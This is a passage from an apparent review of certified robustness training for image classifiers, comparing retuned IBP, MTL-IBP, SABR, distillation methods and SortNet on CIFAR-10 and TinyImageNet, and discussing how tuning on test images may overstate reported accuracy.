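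| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Retuning changed some results more than a new method typically does. SABR gained 11.5 points of clean accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, and CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points of clean accuracy at 2/255. One important setting for IBP and CROWN-IBP was the gradual shift from the ordinary to the bounded loss, a step that later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

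SABR generally did best when clean accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP generally did best when certified accuracy was. At 8/255, the combined front included networks from all four methods, so none was clearly better than the rest. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress at this radius had stalled.

They also criticized the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, which was used in De Palma, CTBench and their own main experiments. When they instead chose settings using a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the fronts were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255. Holding back those images may also have lowered accuracy, so tuning on the test set may not explain the whole gap. But the published figures probably overstate accuracy on new images. The certificates remain valid for the images that the verifier checked.

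### Accuracy in 2026

The next table compares the strongest results for ℓ∞ perturbations with those of pure interval training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. SortNet (2022) belongs to the same family of 1-Lipschitz architectures as the ℓ∞-distance nets.

| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
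| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | De Palma | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

At the two smaller radii, mixing bounds with attacks raised the best certified accuracy about 9 points above that of retuned IBP, on both CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy was also 8 to 12 points higher. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP certified more images than either distillation method, even though it uses no teacher. Nobody has yet reported results for CC-Dist or AD-CERT tuned as thoroughly.

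At 8/255, the best of these ReLU networks has almost 3 points more clean accuracy than retuned IBP, but only half a point more certified accuracy. SortNet's certified accuracy is another 4.6 points higher. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, and proposes distilling adversarially trained teachers into Lipschitz networks instead.
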